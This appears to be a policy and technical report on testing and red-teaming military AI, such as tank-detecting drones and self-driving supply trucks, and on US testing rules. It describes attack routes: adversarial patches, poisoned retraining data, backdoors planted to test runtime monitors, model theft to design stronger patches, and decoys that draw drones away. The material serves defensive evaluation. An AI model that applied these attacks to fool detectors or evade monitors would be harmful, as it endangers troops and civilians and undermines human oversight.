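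To measure accuracy, people have to label a random sample of recent frames. The sample has to include frames in which the model found nothing, or it will contain no missed tanks. If accuracy is normally 90 per cent and people label 100 frames a week, the measured figure will typically vary by 3 points by chance. A drop to 80 per cent would stand out, but a drop to 87 would not. With 1,000 frames the variation is about 1 point, so a drop to 87 would stand out too.

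Neither check is much use against a rare attack. If one frame in 10,000 is attacked, a weekly sample of 1,000 frames has a 90 per cent chance of containing no attacked frame. Drift monitoring is therefore better at detecting changes caused by snow or a new camera than an enemy who uses an adversarial pattern only when it matters.

Retraining on recent images can correct drift, but the new data needs screening for poisoned examples before every update. Updates can also reduce accuracy in older conditions, so a model retrained on snowy winter images should pass the summer tests again before spring.

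### How well do operators catch errors?

Designers often name a human operator as the last safeguard, but how much the operator can catch depends first on what the system displays. In the 2024 figures for tank recognition, soldiers were right 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. If these are shares of real tanks found, and the errors are independent, a soldier who examines every picture alongside the software leaves 0.16 × 0.40, or about 6 per cent, of the tanks unfound. A soldier who checks only the software's marks can remove false ones but cannot recover the 40 per cent of tanks it missed.

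People also check less carefully when a machine is checking too. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, those volunteers missed it more often than volunteers who had no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. The volunteers were not soldiers, and the aid was far simpler than Maven, but the task resembles that of an operator monitoring a mostly reliable detector.

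An army can measure how often its operators catch errors by slipping pictures with known errors into their normal work. The result would apply to tired people on a real shift, which is when the safeguard has to work. The test would also show whether operators catch fewer errors when targeting is faster.

### After an attack is found

Evidence of an attack may come from outside the system, for instance when troops capture a painted tank that drones had flown over for weeks without detecting it. The first step is to preserve the raw frames, the model's outputs and the exact software version. Analysts can then search old video for the same pattern and recheck decisions that relied on the affected footage.

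Commanders must also decide whether to keep using the system. The Department of Defense requires that forces be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Withdrawal is the safest choice if the system can fire on its own, but the analysts who take over will also miss targets. A narrower restriction may be enough. Commanders could keep using a detector to count vehicles but not to choose targets, or accept its reports only where radar confirms them. Similarly, they could reduce a language-model agent's permissions.

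Going back to an earlier version of the model helps if an update contained poisoned data, although a scan for backdoors would still be wise. Going back is unlikely to help against a pattern painted on an object to fool the model, because attacks often transfer between models trained in similar ways.

Retraining can then teach the model, or the tool that removes patches, to cope with the pattern, as it did for RAND's simulated radar detector. The harder question is whether retraining also covers the enemy's next pattern. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-removal tools on a large, varied collection of patches and tested them on two designs that the collection did not contain. These are the detectors' average precision figures after cleaning:

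| Tool | First new design, before and after retraining | Second new design, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4% → 71% | 34% → 64% |
| Adyolo | 18% → 22% | 8% → 38% |
| NAPGuard | 52% → 73% | 50% → 71% |

Training on a variety of patches helped the detector handle unfamiliar ones in every case, but with Adyolo it still missed most people. An army that adds only the captured pattern to its training data would probably see less improvement against unfamiliar patches.

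Speed matters because the enemy keeps the advantage until the new version arrives. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires a demonstration that developers can reprogram a system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour before it is fielded. Rushed retraining can cause new errors, so the retrained model needs at least three tests before it returns to service. The first uses fresh pictures of the captured pattern, the second repeats the original tests on clean pictures, and the third uses a new attack computed against the retrained model, because the enemy will change the paint once it stops working.

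## How does a red team test the whole system?

Retesting a retrained model shows whether it can cope with a new pattern, but an enemy can also attack the rest of the system. A red team plays that enemy, so its tests have to cover the scene, sensors, data links, software and operators as well as the model. DARPA's SABER programme aims to build such a team for self-driving ground vehicles and drones. As of early December 2026, no SABER results appear to be public.

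### Ways into the system

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective bidders, marks eight points where an enemy could attack an AI-enabled system. The enemy could stage scenes that end up in the training data, interfere with a sensor or the link carrying its readings, or break into the database and change the examples stored there. It could also alter the model, degrade the data that reach the model during a mission, probe the model to copy it or recover its training data, or show it a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch. The robustness tests described earlier mostly cover only the last of these.

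Attacks at different points in the system can support each other. For example, a red team that steals a copy of the vision model can use it to design a stronger patch. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on the subject had been "overly focused on the model".

A successful attack on the model may also fail to change what the whole system does. If a truck's camera model reports a boulder on clear ground, but the truck's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects nothing there, the truck may drive on. Only a test of the whole truck can show which sensor its software relies on when the two disagree.

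### The design of SABER

SABER tests whether a red team with the newest techniques and tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. The techniques include physical attacks (such as printing a patch that resists glare), adversarial AI (computing a perturbation), cyber attacks (breaking into a data store) and electronic warfare (using directed energy to disturb a sensor).

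The programme covers only attacks that work through the AI. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), allows a red team to break in and alter a model's parameters so that a vehicle steers wrongly, but not to take over the steering directly. A vehicle could therefore do well in SABER and still be easy to hijack through ordinary hacking. SABER also excludes generative models, such as the language models that other red teams test.

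Contractors develop the attack techniques, and one of them combines these into a shared toolkit. Other developers supply the vehicles and drones. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the effects. It gets no passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters beforehand, so it has to gain access itself. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will receive general information about each system, and that the experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box to almost none.

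The programme lasts 24 months and has four stages:

| Months | Stage | What the red team tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | Plan the exercises and develop the first tools |
| 5–13 | Ground-vehicle exercise | Lower the vehicle's average speed on the way to a goal |
| 14–22 | Drone exercise | Lower the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that succeed |
| 23–24 | Wrap-up | Record the lessons and hand over the tools |

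The two systems differ enough to test whether the methods carry over from one to the other. The ground vehicle will probably have cameras, heat sensors, satellite positioning, lidar and radar, and it follows fairly predictable paths. The drone will probably have only cameras and heat sensors, but the red team can't easily predict which direction it will come from. A bidder's question in the FAQ refers to the ground vehicle as RACER, and DARPA did not correct this. RACER is an off-road self-driving project whose last experiment DARPA ran at Fort Irwin in California.

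### How SABER compares old and new tools

Each exercise includes four experiments of at least a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment the government team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. In the other three it adds the contractors' new ones. DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P · *P* + θ_T · *T* + θ_C · *C*)

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1, and they may differ between the two exercises. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack gets a higher score. The targets for the second, third and fourth experiments are increases of 10, 20 and 40 per cent over the baseline.

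The score can rise without any increase in damage. Suppose all three weights are one third, and in the first experiment the vehicle keeps 80 per cent of its normal speed (*P* = 0.8) while *T* and *C* are both 0.6. The score is 1.5, so the final target is 2.1. The red team could reach it by cutting *T* and *C* to 0.31 each, without slowing the vehicle any further. If time and cost stayed the same, the team would have to slow the vehicle to 23 per cent of its normal speed. Faster and cheaper attacks matter in war, but readers will need all three numbers to know what improved.

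Practice could also distort the comparison between tools. By the ninth month, the red team has had three earlier experiments to learn how the vehicle behaves, so it might do better even with its old tools. A second team that used only existing tools throughout would separate the effect of practice from that of the new tools, but DARPA's published design does not include one. Bastian's presentation also uses the inverse of the score as a stand-in for the system's security risk. A weak system and a skilled red team both raise the score, so it is hard to tell which is responsible.

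### Contracts and results

Awards to three contractors are public. BAE Systems received $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), which makes the NRTK image-testing tools, has a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques, with Scientific Systems Company on its team. The public notices do not identify which contractor builds the shared toolkit.

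DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but Lockheed Martin's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's contract record, *HR001126CE029* (2026). If the programme's 24 months match those dates, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and ends in February 2027, and the drone exercise runs from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the four ground-vehicle experiments could have taken place by now.

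SABER is a Secret-level programme, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The lack of published results is therefore unsurprising and is not evidence that the attacks failed or succeeded. Outsiders may only ever see summaries, so it is important to know what a full record would contain.

### An exercise with a supply truck

ASDNews' *Overland AI Completes Successful Deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026) describes a US Army exercise in which four self-driving supply vehicles cut delivery times by about half. One drove 8 kilometres to resupply a sniper team while soldiers playing the enemy were active nearby. These are the maker's own claims, and they concern how useful the vehicles were, not how well their AI resists attacks.

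Suppose a similar truck has to carry supplies 10 kilometres within 45 minutes. In this invented exercise, the red team puts a printed pattern beside the track to make the truck's camera model report an obstacle on clear ground. The testers keep a record at every step:

| Step | What the red team does | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Watches the truck and works out what it relies on | Hours spent, and which guesses were right |
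| Access | Looks for a part of the system it can influence | Routes tried, including those that failed, and information supplied |
| Preparation | Designs and rehearses the attack | Staff time, computing time and cost |
| Delivery | Puts the pattern in place | Light, weather, distance, and whether anyone noticed |
| Effect on the model | Waits for the truck | Raw sensor data and model outputs, compared with the real scene |
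| Effect on the truck | Observes its behaviour | Speed, stops, and any action by the supervisor |
| Effect on the mission | None | Arrival time and condition of the load |

The testers also need control runs with a plain board in the same place, because any unusual object might slow the truck. Suppose that in 20 control runs the truck averages 20 kilometres an hour and arrives late once. These are the results of 20 runs with the pattern:

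| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The pattern is in the camera's view | 18 |
| The model reports a false obstacle | 15 |
| The truck slows down | 12 |
| The supplies arrive late | 4 |

If the red team tested only the model, it would count the attack as successful in 15 of 18 cases, or 83 per cent. But in three of those 15 runs, the lidar showed clear ground and the truck kept going. In eight more, the truck slowed to 15 kilometres an hour but still arrived in 40 minutes. The attack made the supplies late in only 20 per cent of runs, when the truck slowed to 10 kilometres an hour.

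The truck's average speed across the 20 runs is 16 kilometres an hour, so *P* in DARPA's formula is 0.8. Whether the mission suffered can't be determined from *P* alone. With a deadline of 35 minutes instead of 45, the same runs would include 12 late deliveries, so how serious the weakness is depends on the commander's needs.

The difference between four late runs and one is also weak evidence. If the pattern made no difference to lateness, at least four of the five late runs would still fall in the attacked group by chance about 17 per cent of the time. The fall in speed is clearer because every run contributes to it, so DARPA has good reason to measure speed. The record of each step is still useful. It suggests that letting the lidar overrule the camera more often might help, although the truck could then miss obstacles that only the camera can see.

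Testing some attacks requires a much longer record. DARPA gives the example of an intruder who corrupts a store of retraining data so that a model fails in one kind of terrain but still performs well on test ranges. The effect on the mission would appear only after the next retraining, possibly months later. DARPA plans to test such attacks but does not guarantee that the vehicle's developers will retrain on the poisoned data.

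### Working back from the harm

The truck's red team started with an attack and traced its effects. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame that worked in the opposite direction, using a method called STPA-Sec. The wargame took place at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Users of the method list the losses that matter, then the hazards that could lead to those losses, then the unsafe actions that could create those hazards, and finally the attacks that could cause those actions.

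The imaginary system was a swarm of drones guarding a base under one human operator. The defenders, or blue team, knew its design, but the attackers did not. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. The attackers worked out five tasks that any such system must perform, such as avoiding obstacles and recognising things to report, and all five were in the design. The defenders missed one hazard on the attackers' list, a drone that nobody can control.

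Three attacks were meant to stop a drone from raising an alarm about an intruder. Disguising the intruders as friendly troops failed because the defenders had given their own troops printed tags that the drones could read. Walsh and colleagues left it to practical red teaming to determine whether adversarial patches on the intruders would work. The third attack succeeded because the drones automatically investigated anything ambiguous, so the attackers could draw them away by creating ambiguous signs elsewhere. This did not require the vision model to make a mistake, so no improvement in its robust accuracy would have prevented it.

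The attackers proposed 21 attacks, and 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. These outcomes were judged in a wargame rather than tested in flight, and the totals have no category for undecided cases such as the patches.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks and helps attackers concentrate on serious losses. The second conclusion is better supported, because the attackers found plausible routes to harm without knowing the design. But no team worked without the method, so the wargame cannot show how much the method helped. Both teams also used versions of the same method, so they may have missed the same attacks. If the attackers' list was a fair sample of all possible attacks, the defenders had anticipated about half, which is a reason to run such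 a wargame before building anything. It costs little and shows which attacks are worth an expensive field test.

### Independent, but involved from the start

The National Academies advised the US Air Force in 2023 to set up a permanent red team for AI, test systems against the threats it uncovers, and fund research into the weaknesses it finds. They compared this team to "red air", the crews who play enemy pilots in Air Force training. Those crews have improved the force for decades because pilots face them repeatedly.

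The advice is for red teams to be independent but also part of the testing organisation throughout a system's life. These aims conflict, because a team that works closely with developers learns the system well but may become reluctant to embarrass them, while a separate team may arrive too late for anyone to change the design. The National Academies therefore recommend putting red teams under a senior official in charge of AI testing instead of under the programme that builds the system.

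The National Academies also proposed two scenarios for research. In one, the enemy relies on camouflage and deception without breaking into a computer. These tactics can mislead the finished model and corrupt later training data. In the other, the enemy first breaks into a computer and then attacks the AI. Running both would show how much of a system's safety depends on its ordinary computer security.

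Red teams can help test defences. For example, they can plant a backdoor in the model, trigger it and check whether the runtime monitor detects that the model has failed.

### What can a red team prove?

If a red team repeatedly makes the truck arrive later than it does in control runs, it has proved that this version of the truck has a weakness under those conditions. Failing to delay the truck is much weaker evidence that no weakness exists, because the result depends on the team's skill, time and access.

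The time spent searching greatly affects whether a red team finds a weakness. Suppose a weakness takes an average of ten weeks to find, and the chance of finding it stays constant throughout the search. A one-week test has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, while an enemy who searches for a year has about a 99 per cent chance. Skill also matters, and many published defences that withstood their own developers' attacks later failed against more experienced attackers. Access matters too. If a red team without the model's parameters fails, that is only weak evidence that the system would withstand an enemy who has captured a truck carrying the model and may have extracted them.

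DARPA's plan to vary access partly answers that last objection. Protecting the parameters is worthwhile if an attack works only with full knowledge of the model. If the attack works nearly as well without that knowledge, secrecy gives little protection and the system itself has to change.

Supporters of red teaming can also reply that DARPA intends to repeat its exercises. Four searches of a week each would raise the chance of finding the weakness in the example from 10 to 33 per cent, and work between the experiments would raise it further. Repetition also matters because an old result may not apply once the system has been repaired. SABER will share its findings with the vehicles' developers but does not pay for making the vehicles more robust, so somebody else has to fund the repairs and the retest.

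A shared toolkit makes results depend less on which testers do the work. A less experienced team can repeat attacks that worked before, and testers can compare two vehicles under the same attacks. Bastian's long-term goal is a software agent that recommends techniques for each new system. But developers may prepare for the toolkit instead of the enemy, much as they can tune a model to test pictures they have seen too often. DARPA wants to keep adding techniques, which would help if it adds them as fast as enemies invent them.

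Measured baselines make a failed attack easier to interpret, particularly if testers also measure how well the red team finds weaknesses. They could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the truck's software without telling the team where they are. If the team finds nine, its failure to find other serious weaknesses is moderately reassuring, but if it finds only two, a clean report on the real truck gives very little reassurance. Even finding nine would not show that the team can find unfamiliar kinds of weakness, because testers can plant only the kinds they already know about.

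## What must be shown before a system is fielded?

A red team's findings protect troops only if somebody has to consider them before the system enters service. US rules require independent tests of AI-enabled systems on data the developers have never seen. But none of the main US rules sets a minimum score for robustness, the main testing manual does not cover language models, and officials can waive many requirements. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also cut back the office that oversees these tests and told its staff to field AI faster.

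### "Must" and "may" in the testing manual

The Pentagon uses developmental testing to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Operational testing puts the system in realistic conditions with ordinary troops, and live-fire testing measures how well it survives attack and how well its weapons work. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and no revision appears to be public as of early December 2026.

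Some of its provisions bind testers and others only permit them to do something:

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep an independent test set away from the developers | Required |
| Include conditions that differ from the training data | Required |
| Test the model alone, including under adversarial attack | Optional |
| Test the model inside the whole system, with its operators | Required |
| Include counter-AI techniques, poisoning and evasion in live-fire tests | Required |
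| Make it possible to detect drift promptly | Required |

The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune its settings on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides score the model on the same examples. The fourth, the independent set, shares no examples with the others, and the developers never get it. It must include some examples like those in the training data and some from outside their range. Shaya's radar networks did far worse in new scenes, which shows why examples from outside the training range matter.

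Test data can have "no example in common" with the training data and still closely resemble it, because two video frames taken a second apart count as different examples. The manual partly addresses this by suggesting that testers measure how similar the two sets are, but it does not specify how different they have to be.

A programme can comply without testing attacks on the model alone. This is defensible because an attack that fools a model may not affect the mission, as in the supply truck example. The attacks should then be included in live-fire testing. But US law requires live-fire tests mainly for major programmes, so a cheap drone might undergo neither kind of test. The manual also doesn't specify how strong the attacks should be or how much the attacker should know.

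The manual's largest gap is that it excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The Department of Defense says it will add both when test procedures for them mature. Until then, the manual has no procedure for testing the language models in Maven or GenAI.mil, or a drone that learned to manoeuvre through reinforcement learning.

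### Guidebooks and the review of autonomous weapons

Two 2025 guidebooks cover developmental testing, and both are advisory. The February guidebook on AI-enabled systems states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small input changes can alter their outputs. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers involved from the start of development, when they can still reject untestable requirements. The February guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions.

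The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers systems that act physically on their own, but not decision aids. Software that only marks tanks for an analyst falls under the February guidebook, while a drone that also steers itself falls under both. One method the September guidebook recommends is the assurance case, a written argument that breaks a claim such as "this drone is safe to use over the valley" into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, so that a reader can see which claims lack evidence.

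Weapons may also need approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Testing must show that it works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and that it is robust enough to keep failures to a minimum.

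The current version dates from 2023. Before then, its scope had confused people inside the Pentagon, and some leaders mistook the review for a barrier to building any autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. The revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process but imposed no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. It still lacks specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

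The senior reviews do not apply to weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, or to some defensive systems. A drone that waits for a person to approve each target can therefore avoid the reviews, even if that person approves nearly everything the software suggests. The deputy secretary can also waive them for urgent military need. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers of the directive, including the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

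### One drone, from the first test to the decision

Suppose the army wants the tank-finding drone from earlier sections. It first has to turn "robust" into something testable, for example that the drone must find at least 65 per cent of tanks in its operating area, including in snow. These are invented results for each stage:

| Stage | Tanks found |
|---|---|
| Test set shared with the developers | 94% |
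| Same pictures, under the strongest attack tried | 58% |
| Independent pictures, familiar conditions | 92% |
| Independent pictures, new valleys and snow | 74% |
| The same new pictures, with the model compressed to fit the drone | 71% |
| Operational test with soldiers and an opposing force | 70% (42 of 60) |

The small drop from 94 to 92 per cent suggests that the developers did not tune the model too closely to the shared pictures. The drop to 74 per cent measures natural shift, and the army would have missed it without the independent set. Compression lowers the score by another three points. The operational test then adds the data link, the weather and tired operators.

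The attack result is harder to use because it assumes an enemy who can alter every pixel, and it does not predict how well paint will work. To measure that, a red team has to paint real vehicles and test whether the drone finds them. For example, the drone might find 9 of 30 painted vehicles.

The operational test used only 60 tanks, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way, and the true figure could be below 60 per cent even though the result looks like a pass. To get the margin under 5 points, the army would need to fly past about 320 tanks, which takes more money and range time. An official could reasonably accept the smaller test for a drone that helps scouts but not for one that fires.

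The independent testers report all this, but the official in charge makes the decision. For major programmes, US law requires a report from the operational-test office before full-rate production, though an unfavourable report does not block production. The official might reject the drone, send it back for retraining on painted vehicles, or field it only where radar can confirm its detections. If the drone can fire without an operator's approval, it must also go through the second senior review before fielding. The manual does not specify whether finding 9 of 30 painted tanks is good enough.

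### Does any rule set a number?

The manual requires each programme's test plan to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but lets the programme set the pass marks. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that are "sufficiently robust". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended conditions, but does not specify the level.

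The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) may eventually lead to numerical standards. It orders a Pentagon team to write an assessment framework for AI models, including performance standards, by 1 June 2027. The Pentagon then has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. One criterion for a major system is having at least 500 users a year. Maven, with over 100,000, meets that criterion, but the tank-finding drone might not.

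There is a good case against a single threshold for all systems, because the right figure depends on the mission and on the changes tested. Civil aviation does have one, and engineers must show that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. They do this mostly by analysing parts with known failure rates, which nobody can do for a detector whose failures depend on the patterns an enemy paints to fool it.

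Without a set number, however, a programme can choose its pass mark after seeing the results and so always pass. A workable rule would let each programme choose its own figures but require it to record them before testing starts, along with the conditions, the attacks and the attacker's knowledge. The manual's requirement for measures in the test plan partly meets this rule.

### Britain, NATO and China

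Britain's rules put more weight on making named people responsible. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The ministry's 2022 AI principles require systems to perform within acceptable limits, which each project sets, and require regular reviews of those limits as systems learn or move to new settings.

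British safety practice also relies on the safety case, which is similar to the assurance case in the American guidebook. The project team must argue, with evidence, that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This suits AI fairly well, because the argument can combine test scores, proofs about a runtime monitor and limits on where the system may operate. But the team has an interest in persuading the reviewers, so how reliable a safety case is depends heavily on how sceptical they are.

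NATO mostly leaves weapons approval to its members. Under the principles it adopted in 2021, AI should have well-defined uses, and testing should cover safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout the system's life. In 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, and NATO called for a shared testing network in its revised 2024 strategy. Shared tests would help when allies exchange detections, because one country can end up targeting something that another country's drone misidentified as a tank.

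China publishes far less about its testing requirements. In a 2021 position paper for a United Nations arms forum, it called for human control of weapons and for safer, more reliable AI, but gave no test procedures. Its rules on testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022, include operational tests and assessment in service, but any detailed standards for AI are not public. This limited publication is not evidence that Chinese forces test less. In the Gobi Desert exercise described earlier, one side used decoys against the other's AI-assisted targeting, which is a realistic form of adversarial testing.

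### Cuts to the operational-test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads the office that wrote the manual and oversees tests of the most important programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to drop every function the law does not require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

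The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted the authorised civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All areas, including the front office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

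The office has regained some posts, most noticeably in cyber assessment, but still has about half as many as it once did. The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, but there are now nearly four programmes per post, up from about three.

GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These staff are not neutral, because their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but their account fits the staffing figures and a two-month disruption in access to test data after a support contract stopped. The auditors looked at weapons in general, so the report does not show that any AI-enabled system has failed because of the cuts.

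A second office is also understaffed. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, whose toolkit the testing manual tells testers to use, had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports these figures from another GAO audit. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

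### Orders to move faster

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025. The memo (Department of War, 2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting and barriers to data sharing. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

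The law requires operational tests of major programmes, but the requirements for an independent test set and out-of-distribution examples come from the manual, a department rule. On a plain reading, the board could waive both requirements and the remaining test would still satisfy the law. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

The strategy also has a 30-day rule for frontier models. It orders the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries from vendors so that the latest models *can* be in use within 30 days of release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Kane and Chaudhry describe the rule as a requirement to adopt new models within that time, but an official could hold back a model that failed a test without breaking it. There is still pressure to deploy quickly, because the strategy also orders the office to measure and report its deployment speed.

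Kane and Chaudhry also say that the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, mandates deployment within one month, but it contains no such deadline. The memorandum calls for frontier models to reach staff "without delay" and makes assurance one of its four pillars. It ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and standard methods for testing AI within 120 days (by 3 October). As of early December, neither document appears to be public, though the test methods may stay classified.

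The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make tests more meaningful, because a vendor that updates a model without telling the government can invalidate earlier test results.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would put the review of autonomous weapons into law, beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board. The act would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and require the operational-test office to check that these weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

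### Is slow testing more dangerous than too little?

Hegseth argues that delay also leads to deaths. Obstacles such as testing are now called "operational risks", according to a quotation in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If a better detector spends a year in testing, troops must use a worse one in the meantime. Testing can also become pointless. If a new version arrives every three months and a test takes six months, each report describes a model that is two versions old.

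The opposing argument is that a failure nobody tested for can kill people and destroy trust in a useful system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot did not use machine learning, but it was highly automated, and its crews had little time to question its output. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations.

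Simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the detector now in service finds 60 per cent of tanks. A new version should find 80 per cent, but it may have a hidden fault that cuts the figure to 10. A test would catch the fault four times in five, the army keeps the old version during the test and whenever the test finds a fault, and another version replaces both after a year. The table gives the average share of tanks found over that year:

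| Choice | If 10% of new versions are faulty | If 30% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 60% | 60% |
| Field the new version at once | 73% | 59% |
| Test for two months first | 74% | 69% |
| Test for six months first | 69% | 66% |

A six-month test does more harm than no test when faults are rare, as Hegseth's argument implies, but it is worth having when they are common. The two-month test is best in both cases, so the most useful reform is to make tests faster without making them much worse. The army can learn how often new versions are faulty only by testing them.

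The table includes only missed tanks, which favours fielding the system quickly. If the drone fires at a bus, finding more tanks elsewhere does not make up for it. The argument for fielding quickly is therefore much stronger for a search tool whose output people check than for a weapon that selects its own targets.

It is also unclear whether testing is holding the Pentagon back. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but report that the Pentagon still missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. They argue that the department is now short of the capacity to evaluate and absorb new systems. In May 2026 it raised the number of frontier-AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities to evaluate them. Kane and Chaudhry also criticise the presidential memorandum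 for naming no office responsible for assurance. This is a little too strong, because the memorandum assigns the test methods to the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence.

### Testing every version and releasing in stages

The September guidebook recommends continuous testing, which is meant to allow fast releases without making testing less thorough. Each time the developers change the model, software reruns a standard set of tests covering past failures, bad weather and known attacks, among other things. People then spend their time on whatever has changed. The testing manual similarly requires testers to automate as much as they can, and programme managers to set criteria for when a fielded system needs testing again.

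If developers can keep submitting new versions of a system until one passes, a bad version may pass by luck. Suppose a version that should fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developers submit 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, even if the testers use fresh pictures every time. Reusing the same pictures makes the problem worse. Testers can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts, or by making any version that passes take a second test on pictures kept for that purpose.

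Staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. The tank-finding software might first run alongside human analysts who don't see its output, so that its errors affect nothing and the army can compare its answers with theirs. It could next advise one unit in familiar terrain, then more units, and only later choose where the drone looks. The September guidebook includes a related idea, task-based certification, which approves a system for particular tasks, so software approved to count vehicles would need separate approval to pick targets.

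A staged release works only if there is a way to stop it. The January strategy also calls for constant experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years", but the measures it requires are speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission. Because a widely used detector can still be wrong, each stage needs an error rate, fixed beforehand, at which the army halts the release or returns to the earlier version. The manual already requires testers to support such a return.

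Field use is also more likely to reveal failures caused by snow than failures caused by an enemy, who may hold back a pattern that fools the drone until the drone is in wide use. Adversarial tests therefore have to continue during the release.

A month is enough to run automated tests and a short red-team exercise on a new language model and release it for routine office work only. It is probably too short to establish how the model handles intercepted documents that an enemy may have written. A staged version of the 30-day rule would give staff the model quickly but withhold its access to intelligence files and tools until testers had finished.

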